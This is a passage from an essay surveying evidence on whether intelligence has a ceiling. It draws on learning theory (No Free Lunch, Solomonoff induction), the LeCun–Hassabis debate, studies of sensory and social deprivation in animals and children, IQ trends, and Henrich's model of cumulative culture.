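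They also tested language models on number sequences generated from small arithmetic formulas. For example, $(2+i)\times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the size of its formula. The probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, gave to a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose, and the larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly. At least part of this preference comes from the architecture, because the older GPT-2 also favoured repetitive sequences of 0s and 1s before any training, when its parameters were still random. Training then made the preference stronger.

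Goldblum and colleagues also questioned the common lesson that a human expert must choose a suitable method for each problem. They imagined a program that tries 100 million models and keeps whichever does best on 20,000 held-back examples. They calculated that the winner's error on new cases would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-back ones. (Their formula actually gives about 2.4.) This is consistent with Wolpert's result on cross-validation, because the guarantee depends on new cases coming from the same source as the held-back ones and doesn't ensure that any of the models is good. With random labels, the winner would score close to 50 percent on the held-back examples and, as the calculation implies, on new cases too.

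These experiments are good evidence that many practical problems share structure and that one kind of network can exploit it. But they cover only problems that people had already chosen to collect data on, and the arithmetic formulas are a very small fraction of possible programs. A bias towards simplicity also does not amount to Solomonoff induction. Goldblum and colleagues noted that transformers, the networks behind language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input, so they cannot carry out some short and simple algorithms.

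### Can past success justify a bias?

In September 2026, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland argued in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that it is circular to justify a bias toward simplicity by its past success. Trusting a bias because of its record, they say, is itself learning from examples, so No Free Lunch applies to that too. They don't dispute the findings of Goldblum and colleagues.

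The three-input problems from the previous section show how. Each problem has one of eight possible labeling rules. Suppose a learner meets ten problems in order and finds out the complete rule for each of the first nine, which is 000 every time. Of the $8^{10}$ possible series of ten rules, exactly eight begin with those nine, one for each possible tenth rule. If all series are equally likely, the learner can infer nothing about the tenth rule from the first nine. Ebtekar and colleagues prove this for any number of problems, inputs and labels.

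The theorem's limit also applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures whose genes specify an answer from 0 to 18 for each number from 0 to 18. Each day the environment presents one number, and a creature survives only if it answers with that same number. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contains every possible set of answers in equal proportion, only one creature in 6,859 survives all three days. The survivors have passed three tests of the rule "repeat what you see", but if the fourth day brings a new number, only one in 19 of them will answer correctly, the same rate as on the first day. Selection has removed the creatures that failed without making the survivors any better at answering new numbers.

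The result changes if the original population already favours some rules. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that this was true in nature, because molecules can form simple computing mechanisms more easily than complicated ones. Creatures that compute "repeat what you see" would then be common from the beginning, and more than one in 19 would survive the fourth day. Evolution can refine such a bias, but it needs an initial bias to work from. The same is true of a child, a scientist or a machine that learns how to learn.

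So something other than experience has to justify the preference for simplicity, and here there is an old objection: what counts as simple depends on the language we use. After the examples 4, 8 and 11, most people would guess that the rule is $f(x) = x$. But

$$g(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

with the result reduced to its remainder on division by 19, fits all three examples equally well and gives 9 for an input of 0. It looks contrived only because our notation makes it long. In a programming language that had a one-letter command for $g$, that rule would be the short one. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that we can describe any preference whatever as a preference for simplicity if we choose a suitable code, so that "simplicity" threatens to become a name for whatever we already believe.

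The traditional defence is that the choice of language makes only a limited difference. Any general-purpose language can run a translator for any other, so the length of the shortest program changes by no more than the length of the translator. Over a long enough sequence, that difference hardly matters. But the translator might be enormous, and over short sequences its length could determine which ones count as simple. Lattimore and Hutter expected the effects of this choice to disappear in sets of more than about a thousand inputs if we use a "natural" computer, but this leaves open what makes a computer natural.

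Ebtekar and colleagues replace simplicity with accessibility. Information is accessible to a learner who can obtain it with a short instruction. To get the text of *Hamlet*, one person would need the whole play dictated, another could use a short download command, and someone who knows it by heart needs only the title. The information a learner can access this way is its "information vantage point". For a program, this might include the files on its computer and a copy of the web. Ebtekar and colleagues write that genes, education, experience and culture enrich a person's vantage point. The vantage point therefore includes most of what this report calls context.

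They then give Solomonoff induction access to everything in the vantage point, which they call $q$, and compare it with a rival predictor that runs a program $p$. For any data $x$, they prove that

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \leq MI^q(p : x) + c.$$

$L$ is the total loss in bits, as in the coin example. $M^q$ is Solomonoff induction with access to $q$, $\mu_p$ is the rival, and $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the rival or the data. $MI^q(p:x)$ is the number of bits that $M^q$ would save on $x$ if it also had access to $p$.

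To prove this, suppose $M^q$ had access to the rival's program. It could run that program, so it would lose at most a constant more than the rival. Without this access, the rival's lead is therefore at most the amount by which access would reduce $M^q$'s loss, plus the constant. A program that contains a list of the next 200 tosses of a fair coin will beat Solomonoff induction by about 200 bits, but only because it was given 200 bits of the answer. Similarly, the fixed rule beat Laplace's by 4 bits because somebody had put the right number into it beforehand.

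A further theorem shows that writing a program to invent such a rival does not avoid the limit. On average, a program of $r$ bits can produce predictors with at most about $r$ bits of this kind of information, even if it makes random choices. An engineer can pass on what she knows to a machine, but neither of them can create knowledge of the data from nothing.

This is a precise and proven version of the ceiling claim. For a given vantage point, there is a limit to how well anyone can predict, and no improvement in architecture will raise it by much. But the theorem doesn't place that limit near human performance. Solomonoff induction has unlimited computing time and uses every regularity in the information it can reach. In a footnote, Ebtekar and colleagues separate two kinds of knowledge that we have and past thinkers lacked. The first kind, such as readings from new telescopes, is knowledge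 nobody could have worked out by thinking. The second kind follows from what people already knew, and they suggest that with infinite computation "perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer". If they are right, part of the knowledge a culture accumulates saves people thinking time, and a better or faster thinker would depend on it less.

The result guarantees only that no accessible rival will do much better than Solomonoff induction, not that the world will remain predictable. It also depends on scoring predictions by probabilities. If we count mistakes instead, there are sequences on which Solomonoff induction gets every digit wrong, while a predictor that always gives the same answer is right at least half the time. No computer can construct such a sequence, so we shouldn't expect to meet one by accident. Solomonoff induction also ignores how much computation it requires,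 and Ebtekar and colleagues describe the evidence that neural networks approximate it as preliminary. Their coauthor Hutter also helped to create the universal measure of intelligence and the 2011 proof, so these three results come from one school of thought. Several philosophers dispute the paper's claims for Solomonoff induction, as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge.

### LeCun and Hassabis

Whether anything deserves the name "general intelligence" became a public dispute in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialized and its apparent generality is an illusion. As an example, he said people play chess badly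 compared with computers because they cannot remember and search enough possible moves.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that because of No Free Lunch, any practical, finite system must specialize to some degree in the kinds of problems it learns from. But he said a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought human brains and large AI models come close to being such systems, and compared them to Turing machines, the idealized computers that can run any program. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

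Hassabis's distinction is sound, and it refutes the argument from No Free Lunch. His appeal to Turing machines is weaker, because a system that can run every program may still be unable to find the right one. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but if it runs Laplace's rule, it will never detect that heads and tails alternate. A system could try every program in turn, but there are about $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits, so his claim depends heavily on the qualifier "given enough time".

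LeCun's chess example has a different weakness. If people are bad at chess compared with what is possible, then human ability is far from the limit in at least one intellectual activity. That is evidence against human generality, as he intended, but it is also evidence against a ceiling on intelligence close to human level.

### The argument from finite resources

LeCun and three colleagues developed his position in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026). They reply to Hassabis that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, their limited memory, time and attention allow them to handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. They say that definitions of artificial general intelligence that claim true generality "fall prey" to No Free Lunch. They restate the point in terms of energy, saying that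 a system with finite energy will do better by learning a finite set of tasks than by spreading its energy over infinitely many, because each task's share would approach zero.

The argument about energy is separate from the No Free Lunch theorems. The theorems don't involve energy, so they would apply equally to a computer with an unlimited supply. The energy argument would apply even in a perfectly orderly world where every problem was simple. It needs to be tested separately because it could succeed even if the argument from the theorems fails.

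The point about infinity is correct but proves little, since nobody needs a machine that performs infinitely many tasks equally well. It also isn't decisive against Legg and Hutter's definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues reject as unfeasible. The weights in that formula add up to a finite total, so some finite set of environments accounts for nearly all of the score. That set might still be far too large to master, but an agent could concentrate on the environments with the most weight.

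With a finite number of tasks, whether a generalist needs less effort than a group of specialists depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose each of ten tasks requires 90 units of effort on skills that all ten share, such as reading or arithmetic, and 10 units on skills of its own. Ten specialists who learn separately need 1,000 units. One generalist needs only 190, because it learns the shared part once. If the tasks share nothing, the generalist saves nothing, and if learning one task interferes with another, it does worse. Goldfeder and colleagues note that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but can cause "negative transfer" when they compete for the same parts of a network. The experiments with airline delays and image networks suggest that sharing is common, but they don't measure how common it is across everything people do.

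One version of the argument survives. Given the same resources, a system free to concentrate on one task should do at least as well at it as a system that must also do others, because the specialist could copy the generalist and ignore the other tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and conclude that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. But the principle doesn't show how large the specialist's advantage is, and it doesn't apply when the generalist has more resources. AlphaFold's success doesn't show the size of the advantage either, because it didn't come from a comparison with a general system that had the same budget and data.

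Finite resources matter most for computation. A predictor that considers a million hypotheses incurs only 20 bits of extra loss, but evaluating each one separately takes a million times the work. Goldfeder and colleagues add that some standard planning problems are intractable in the worst case, so an agent has to exploit the particular structure of the problems it faces, though they say planning is still possible in practice. These limits apply to every agent, including humans, and are a reason to expect a capable machine to have specialized parts.

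Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry might match specialized systems at both tasks if it passed each one to a suitable part of itself. A machine that contained many specialized parts, and could train new ones when it needed them, would have what most people mean by general intelligence.

Goldfeder and colleagues' own goal for the field comes close to this. They define "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as the capacity to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans can't. They say their definition most resembles Chollet's from 2019, though they refuse to call this intelligence general, and they propose to measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. Chollet had used the absence of general intelligence as a premise in arguing that no machine could rapidly surpass humanity. Goldfeder and colleagues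 also call universal generality a myth in practice, but they think it may be possible to build a machine that could learn to surpass people at any given human task, even if it never mastered all of them.

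## Can a mind develop without its usual senses, body and upbringing?

Chollet also supported his case with examples of how minds develop. In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he imagines a human baby's brain grafted into an octopus's body and predicts that it would fail to control the body and "would quickly die off". He thinks an infant's brain cannot begin to learn without its built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a head that moves.

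Chollet may well be right about the baby. Yudkowsky allows for this in the reply published by MIRI, but uses his earlier coin predictors to ask what would follow. The motor cortex, which directs movement, might resemble the rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Or it might resemble Laplace's rule, starting as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. This predictor also begins at 0.73, but it updates with each flip. If the coin lands heads 7 percent of the time, its estimate will be about 0.13 after 1,000 flips and 0.08 after 10,000. Strong initial expectations slow learning but don't prevent it. A baby on the seabed might starve long before it had learned enough, so we couldn't tell from its death which kind of predictor it had.

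Yudkowsky adds that people could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, much as they learn to drive cars and fly planes. He thinks that if our ancestors had sometimes been born into random bodies, we would have evolved a motor cortex that could cope with them.

He argues more generally that genes come to rely on whatever is always present, because nothing selects against doing so. Human vision doesn't develop properly without light in childhood, but our ancestors' children always had light. If a tenth of them had grown up in darkness, evolution might have made the retina send the brain practice patterns of its own. So a brain's need for an input doesn't show how much information the input supplies, just as a seed's need for water doesn't mean the water contains the plan of the plant.

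### Growing up without sight

Mice have something close to the mechanism that Yudkowsky imagined. They are born with their eyes closed but can detect motion as soon as their eyes open. Before then, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Retinal waves prime visual motion detection by simulating future optic flow* that these waves resemble the way a scene moves past a moving animal, and that they prepare the brain's circuits to detect real motion. A mouse's visual system therefore gets some of its early training from inside the animal.

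In the early 1960s, the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye in newborn kittens and later recorded from cells in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* reports that only 1 of 84 cells in their early work responded to the deprived eye. The kittens were also clumsy when they had to use that eye. According to *Against cortical reorganisation*, the same procedure affected an adult cat's cortex far less, so the timing of the deprivation matters as well as its length.

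*Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* recounts that when Hubel and Wiesel closed both eyes from birth, more than half of the cells still responded to both. If the cells had stopped responding only because they lacked input, closing both eyes should have done at least as much damage as closing one. When Hubel and Wiesel covered the two eyes in turn, so that each eye received light but the two never worked together, nearly every cell ended up responding to only one eye. They concluded that the eyes compete for cells, and that the closed eye had lost its cells to the open one. The damage from closing one eye is therefore a bad measure of the information that eye would have provided. These results don't show that normal sight develops in the dark, since a cell can respond to light in an animal that sees very poorly.

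Recovery can take days to begin. *Documentation of the Development of Various Visuomotor Responses in Typically Reared Kittens* describes two kittens that had one eye closed for three weeks from the age of 30 days. With the other eye, they followed a moving pendulum for about 50 seconds of a one-minute test. For six days after the closed eye was reopened, they could follow the pendulum with it only when the pendulum dragged along the floor and made a noise. On the seventh day, one kitten followed the pendulum for five seconds and struck at it four times.

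Chicks are better subjects for studying how much visual experience a brain needs, because they can see and walk soon after hatching. In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, Wood and Wood (2015) controlled everything that newly hatched chicks saw. The chicks learned to recognise an object from other angles after seeing only three images of it, taken from viewpoints 15 degrees apart. The kind of image mattered more than the number. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects that had visible surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects, even after seeing the drawings from every side.

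Few people provide comparable evidence, because doctors in rich countries usually treat curable blindness in infancy. Project Prakash, a medical and scientific programme in India, finds children who missed this treatment. By 2013 it had screened more than 40,000 children and operated on over 400, according to *Restoring Vision through “Project Prakash”*. With these patients, researchers could test a question William Molyneux asked in 1688. If someone born blind could tell a cube from a sphere by touch and then gained sight, would they recognise the two shapes by looking?

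The project's researchers tested five patients, aged 8 to 17, within two days of surgery. Before their operations, none could make out shapes by sight. In each trial a patient examined a large, simple shape from a children's toy set and then had to pick it out from a pair. The patients were right 98 percent of the time when they felt both the first object and the pair, and 92 percent of the time when they saw both. But when they felt the first object and had to choose by sight, they were right only 58 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers were able to test three of the patients again later, with new objects. All three had improved greatly without special training, one of them in only five days.

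Schwenkler (2012), in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, objects that the first result might have nothing to do with the link between touch and sight, because the patients may not yet have seen the objects well enough to grasp their shapes. They could have told two objects apart by a corner or an edge without seeing either as a solid thing. The researchers themselves thought the patients had learned to match simple features such as corners and curves, because other work suggested that learning to see scenes as separate objects takes months.

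Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024), in *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, avoided the problem of damaged vision by using chicks that hatched in darkness. Each chick spent at least a day in the dark with either smooth cubes or cubes with metal bolts sticking out. Young chicks tend to stay near familiar objects, so Versace and colleagues tested recognition by putting each chick in a lit arena where it could see both kinds of cube but touch neither. Of the time they spent near either cube, chicks that had felt smooth cubes spent 61 percent near the smooth one, compared with 45 percent for chicks that had felt bumpy ones. The difference appeared within the first minute that the chicks could see anything. The analysis excluded the roughly 30 percent of chicks that never approached either cube. Still, at least one kind of brain can connect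 touch with sight before it has experienced the two together.

The results from chicks can't establish how humans do it. Whatever caused the patients' first failure, they overcame it quickly. They needed visual experience, as the dependence claim predicts, but only days or months of it for this particular task, even after at least eight years without useful sight.

### When sight arrives by another route

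Experiments on ferrets test whether a piece of cortex is built for one sense. Researchers operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays signals from the ear to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex therefore received signals from the eye. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur found in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* that this cortex developed groups of cells that responded most strongly to edges at a particular angle, an arrangement typical of visual cortex.

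But the ferrets might still have experienced the light as sound. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains how Sur and two other colleagues tested this by rewiring only one side of each ferret's brain. They trained each ferret to go one way when it heard a sound and the other way when the normal side of its brain received a flash of light. When they then presented a light that only the rewired side could detect, the ferrets went the way they had learned to go for light. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones using the rewired pathway, though not as sharply as normal ferrets.

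These experiments weaken Chollet's picture of a brain that fits only its usual body. The same patch of tissue can process sounds or images, depending on its input, which suggests that its way of learning is fairly general. The ferrets' blurrier vision suggests that some specialization remains, as one would expect from a brain that evolved for particular senses. *Against cortical reorganisation* questions claims that brain areas take on entirely new functions, and attributes many famous examples to abilities the areas already had. If that is also true here, an ordinary ferret's auditory cortex has an unused ability to process images. Neither interpretation supports the idea that a brain is useless outside the situation it evolved for. But because the rewired ferrets kept their own bodies, the experiments don't show whether a brain could control an octopus's arms.

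### Learning about appearances without seeing them

People born blind learn a good deal about what things look like. In 2019 the psychologists Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 adults who had been blind from birth to rank animals by size and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. Their answers agreed substantially with those of sighted people, except on colour.

Kim and her colleagues concluded that blind people had mostly worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived, rather than remembering what others had told them. If descriptions were their main source, they should have known most about colour, which sighted people found the easiest feature to put into words. Someone who knows that a bat is a flying mammal can infer that it has fur and wings, but not what colour it is. In a later study, Bedny's group found that blind and sighted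 adults reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups expected two examples of a natural kind, such as a gemstone, to have the same colour more often than two cars, and they reasoned the same way about invented objects on an imaginary island.

Language models that train only on text are a more extreme test, since they have no senses. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark examined Llama 2, a text-only model from Meta, as it processed place names. They fitted a simple formula that converted the model's internal activity into latitude and longitude for some places, and the formula then gave roughly correct positions for others. The model had learned a rough map of the world from text. Another group asked GPT-3 and its successors to rate how similar pairs of colours or musical notes were. They used these ratings to reconstruct the colour wheel and the spiral that psychologists use to represent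 musical pitch.

Models do much less well on what it is like to use a body. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared several language models with people on about 4,400 words. People had rated each word for features such as how pleasant it was, how strongly they experienced its meaning through sight or smell, and how much it involved moving the hands or feet. The models came close to human ratings on features unrelated to the senses, but did less well on sensory features and worst on those involving movement. Models also trained on images were closer to people on features related to vision, which suggests that some of the gap came from missing input. Word ratings are an indirect measure, however, because a model could misjudge how much people use their feet in dancing and still give correct instructions for a dance, or judge it correctly and give wrong instructions.

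Blind people and language models both still depend on someone's senses. Llama 2 learned where cities are from text that came from people who had travelled and made maps. This evidence therefore contradicts only a strict form of the dependence claim, that each mind needs its own eyes to know anything about what eyes reveal. Some of the information can come through other people, and a learner can infer more from it than it was told. Learning this way works less well for colour and movement.

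### Feral children and Genie

Chollet also gave a real example, children who grow up in the wild. He wrote that they "become effectively animals" and can no longer learn language or human behaviour, though he admitted that the evidence was relatively scarce.

These cases are also poor evidence. Nobody examined the children before their isolation, and parents may have been more likely to abandon a child who already had a disability. Victor, a boy who came out of the woods in southern France around 1800, learned to read a few words but hardly to speak. The physician Philippe Pinel thought at the time that Victor had been impaired from the start, and some later writers have suspected autism. Some stories are also unreliable. The best-known account of children raised by wolves, about two girls in Bengal in the 1920s, depends on the testimony of the missionary who ran their orphanage, and later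 investigators concluded that much of it was false.

Researchers know much more about Genie, a girl whom California authorities found in 1970, when she was 13. Her father had kept her shut in a room since she was a toddler, tied her down for most of the day and beaten her when she made a noise. Over the next few years she learned many words but never mastered ordinary grammar. Nobody can tell how much of this was due to her lack of conversation, because she had also suffered hunger, violence and terror, a doctor had suspected a developmental disability before the confinement began, and there was no comparison child. Her case is therefore consistent with the idea that a child can't acquire a full language after a certain age, but doesn't establish it. She also did very well on some tests of visual perception, which contradicts Chollet's claim that such children lack "any human intelligence".

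The American sociologist Kingsley Davis described a girl he called Isabelle, who spent her first six and a half years shut away with her mother, who was deaf and could not speak. Isabelle seemed severely disabled when specialists began teaching her, but within about two years she spoke well and had reached a normal level for her age. Her recovery shows that years without language don't always do permanent damage. It doesn't contradict Genie's case, because Isabelle was younger and had always had her mother's company.

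### A randomized trial in Bucharest

Children in institutions provide better evidence, because there are enough of them to compare. They usually have food and shelter but little individual attention. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* reports that, in many studies, children adopted at older ages tend to have lower IQs. However, none of those studies assigned children at random, and families might have chosen the healthier or livelier children first.

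The Bucharest Early Intervention Project removed this difficulty. Its researchers screened 187 young children in six Romanian institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions. They drew identifiers from a hat to assign 68 of the other 136 to foster care and 68 to "care as usual", which at first meant staying in the institution. The children were about 22 months old on average. Bucharest had almost no foster care when the study began in 2001, so the researchers recruited and paid for 56 foster families. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* describes the design and says the study never kept a child in an institution for the sake of the research.

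Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, report the results at age 18. The average IQ in the general population is 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The young adults assigned to foster care had an average IQ of 73.5, compared with 64.7 for those assigned to care as usual. The estimated effect of the assignment is 9 points, but only 95 members of the two groups took part at this age, and the data are compatible with an effect of anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. Tests from the age of 30 months onwards had also shown benefits, and the multilevel analysis detected no sign that they faded as the children grew up.

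The trial probably underestimates how much difference family care makes. Humphreys and colleagues compare the groups as they were first assigned, regardless of where the children lived later. This keeps the comparison fair, but the groups' lives became more alike over time. By 18, all but 13 of the children assigned to care as usual had moved into families, while more than half of those in the foster group had left their original foster family. In effect, the study compares early, well-supported family care with family care that usually came later.

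Humphreys and colleagues think that relationships account for much of the benefit. Statistically, the quality of caregiving explained about half of the effect, and the security of the children's attachment to a caregiver, assessed at age three and a half, explained about 70 percent, with some overlap between the two. The researchers could not rule out other causes, such as better food or schools. The largest gain was in verbal ability, at 11 points. The differences in working memory and in reasoning about visual patterns were smaller and might have been due to chance.

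Foster care made up less than a third of the 30-point gap between the care-as-usual group and young Romanians who had never lived in an institution, who scored 94.8 on average. This comparison was not randomized, so the families of the abandoned children may have differed in health, nutrition during pregnancy or other ways. But other research also suggests that recovery is incomplete. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* cites a study of adults whom British families had adopted from Romanian orphanages as children. Differences in their brain structure partly accounted for their lower IQs.

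The Bucharest trial is the strongest evidence here for the dependence claim. Context had a causal effect on the children's abilities, and it lasted for at least 16 years. But it was a matter of degree. Even the young adults who had received the least care had, on average, abilities far beyond those of any other animal. (They had also had far more human company than Genie, so the trial can't tell us what total isolation would do.)

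### Schooling and the rise in test scores

The trial took children from severe neglect to something nearer ordinary family life, so it doesn't show that an equally large improvement on ordinary life would help as much. Humphreys and colleagues note that IQ gains from early enrichment programmes typically fade, with some exceptions. In the Carolina Abecedarian Project, disadvantaged American children who received high-quality early education still had higher IQs than a comparison group at 21. One explanation for the fading is that children return to poorer homes and schools when a programme ends. If so, abilities depend on a good environment throughout childhood.

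Schooling is the best-measured form of enrichment. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. People with higher IQs tend to stay in school longer, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of schooling, and the two researchers included only studies that addressed this problem. On average, each extra year of education raised IQ by 3.4 points, but the estimates varied by method. Studies that adjusted for an earlier intelligence test found a gain of about 1.2 points per year, and studies of laws that made children stay in school longer found about 2.1. A third group found about 5.2 points by comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but differ by a year of schooling.

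We can't simply multiply this gain by the number of years someone spends at school. That would give about 41 points for twelve years, but Ritchie and Tucker-Drob said they did not know whether the effects add up in this way. They also couldn't say whether school improves general ability or particular skills that the tests happen to require.

The same uncertainty affects the largest known change in test scores. Scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect after James Flynn. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries between 1909 and 2013 and found an average gain of nearly 3 points per decade. By today's standards, the average person in 1909 would have had an IQ of a little over 70, about the same as the Bucharest foster group, although the average adult of 1909 was not disabled.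 The gains were larger on abstract puzzles than on tests of knowledge and vocabulary. Much of the rise probably reflects practice with a style of thinking that schools and modern jobs encourage, though better health and nutrition may have contributed too.

In some countries the trend has since reversed. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) studied the scores of Norwegian men called up for military service. Scores rose for men born between 1962 and the mid-1970s, then fell for those born up to 1991. One possible explanation was that the population had changed, for instance through immigration or because parents with lower scores were having more children. To test this, they compared brothers, who have the same parents. Younger brothers outscored older ones while the national average was rising and did worse once it was falling. These differences were about large enough to account for the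 whole trend. Something in the men's surroundings must therefore have caused both the rise and the fall, but the study doesn't identify what it was.

The reversal is hard to explain for anyone who expects individual minds to improve steadily as civilization does. Norway did not lose books, computers or scientific knowledge between the 1970s and the 2000s. Either its young men were getting less from them than before, or they were developing abilities that the tests don't measure.

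### What these effects say about a ceiling

Severe neglect seems to lower IQ by tens of points, while programmes that improve on an ordinary childhood produce smaller gains that often fade. This fits the idea that ordinary family life already supplies most of the care a human brain can use. If so, the brain would be the bottleneck, whereas Chollet claims that the environment currently is. The effects of schooling support him more, because they suggest that most people could still gain from additional teaching. Whether the brain or the environment is the bottleneck may depend on which part of the environment we consider.

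Neither kind of evidence can show how intelligent a mind with a different architecture could become, because everyone in these studies had a human brain. Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the same make and model, with the same engine and slightly different ornaments. A year of school adds a few IQ points for humans, who forget much of what they hear and sit in class for a few hours a day. The same lessons might do much more for a learner that remembered all of them, or nothing for one that couldn't follow speech. A few psychologists tried such a comparison by raising apes in human homes.

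IQ is also the wrong scale for measuring a ceiling on intelligence, because a score only compares a person with others of the same age. If everyone did twice as well on a test, the average score would still be 100 once the publishers updated the norms.

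## How much of human ability is stored in culture rather than in brains?

Intelligence tests compare people who grew up with much the same tools and knowledge, so they can't measure how much these contribute. Chollet thinks they contribute most of human intelligence. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes the 2017 essay in which Chollet calls an individual human "pretty much useless on its own". Chollet adds that a scientist's own thinking may matter no more to a discovery than one transistor matters to a chip.

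A famous case illustrates the first of these claims. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The Yandruwandha gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour. The explorers learned to gather and grind nardoo themselves and ate a lot of it, but they grew weaker and died. A common explanation is that badly prepared nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared it in a way that made it safer, and the explorers had copied only part of the method. A third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

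### How skill accumulates

Anthropologists call this kind of knowledge cumulative culture, because it builds up over generations beyond what one person could invent. It depends first on faithful copying. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, describes how hunters in Tierra del Fuego made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools and ten materials. Small errors could ruin the arrow. A learner who gets each step right 95 percent of the time will get all 14 right about half the time, and the method has less than a 3 percent chance of passing intact through five such learners in a row. If each step is copied with 99 percent accuracy, that chance rises to 49 percent. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares faithful copying to a ratchet, because it stops a skill from slipping back.

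Copying only preserves what people know. Henrich thinks that people find the obvious improvements to a tool within a few generations, and that later improvements come mostly from lucky mistakes and occasional experiments. Improvements spread because learners choose whom to copy. If everyone copies the best net-maker, and the learners' errors cancel out, the average net-maker of the next generation will be as good as the best of the last. The best net-maker of the new generation will be better still, and the following generation can copy her. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who pioneered the mathematical study of cultural evolution, described this process in the 1980s.

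### Henrich's model

In practice the errors don't cancel out, since most learners end up worse than the expert they copy. Henrich built a model to find out when a group can improve anyway. In it, $N$ learners all copy the most skilled person. The typical copy falls short of that person's skill by $\alpha$, and $\beta$ measures how widely the copies vary. In each generation the group's average skill, $\bar z$, changes by

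$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta(\varepsilon + \ln N),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a constant of about 0.577. The formula combines a gain and a loss. Henrich assumes that skill follows a lopsided bell curve, on which the best of $N$ people is about $\beta \ln N$ better than the average person. Copies of the best person fall short of her by $\alpha - \varepsilon\beta$ on average. The group therefore improves only if

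$$N > e^{\alpha/\beta - \varepsilon}.$$

The effect of losing people depends on how hard the skill is to copy. These figures set $\beta$ at 1:

| | Simple skill ($\alpha = 5$) | Complex skill ($\alpha = 8$) |
|---|---|---|
| Change per generation with 4,000 learners | +3.9 | +0.9 |
| Change per generation with 1,000 learners | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| Learners needed to avoid decline | about 83 | about 1,700 |

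When the group shrinks from 4,000 to 1,000, it keeps improving at the simple skill but starts to lose the complex one. Individuals may still reinvent the lost technique occasionally, but it will fade again because too few people are there to copy it well.

Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities, so the model compares populations and not brains. But $\alpha$ depends partly on the learner, so even in a model built to show the importance of population size, better learners can maintain a skill in a much smaller group. If learners lost only half as much in copying the complex skill, so that $\alpha$ was 4, a group of 31 could maintain what had required about 1,700 people.

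### Did Tasmania lose its skills?

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich reports that when Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland coast 200 kilometres away had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had made bone tools at least 18,000 years ago but stopped roughly 3,500 years ago. They also seem to have given up fishing and warm clothing, though their stone tools improved slightly. Henrich estimates that about 800 people were learning any one skill, excluding children, older people and whichever sex didn't practise it.

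Some archaeologists had argued that Tasmanians dropped these things because they no longer needed them in their climate. Henrich responds with the example of the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a colder place on similar food and had bows, harpoons, nets and sewn clothes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had regular contact with larger groups to the north.

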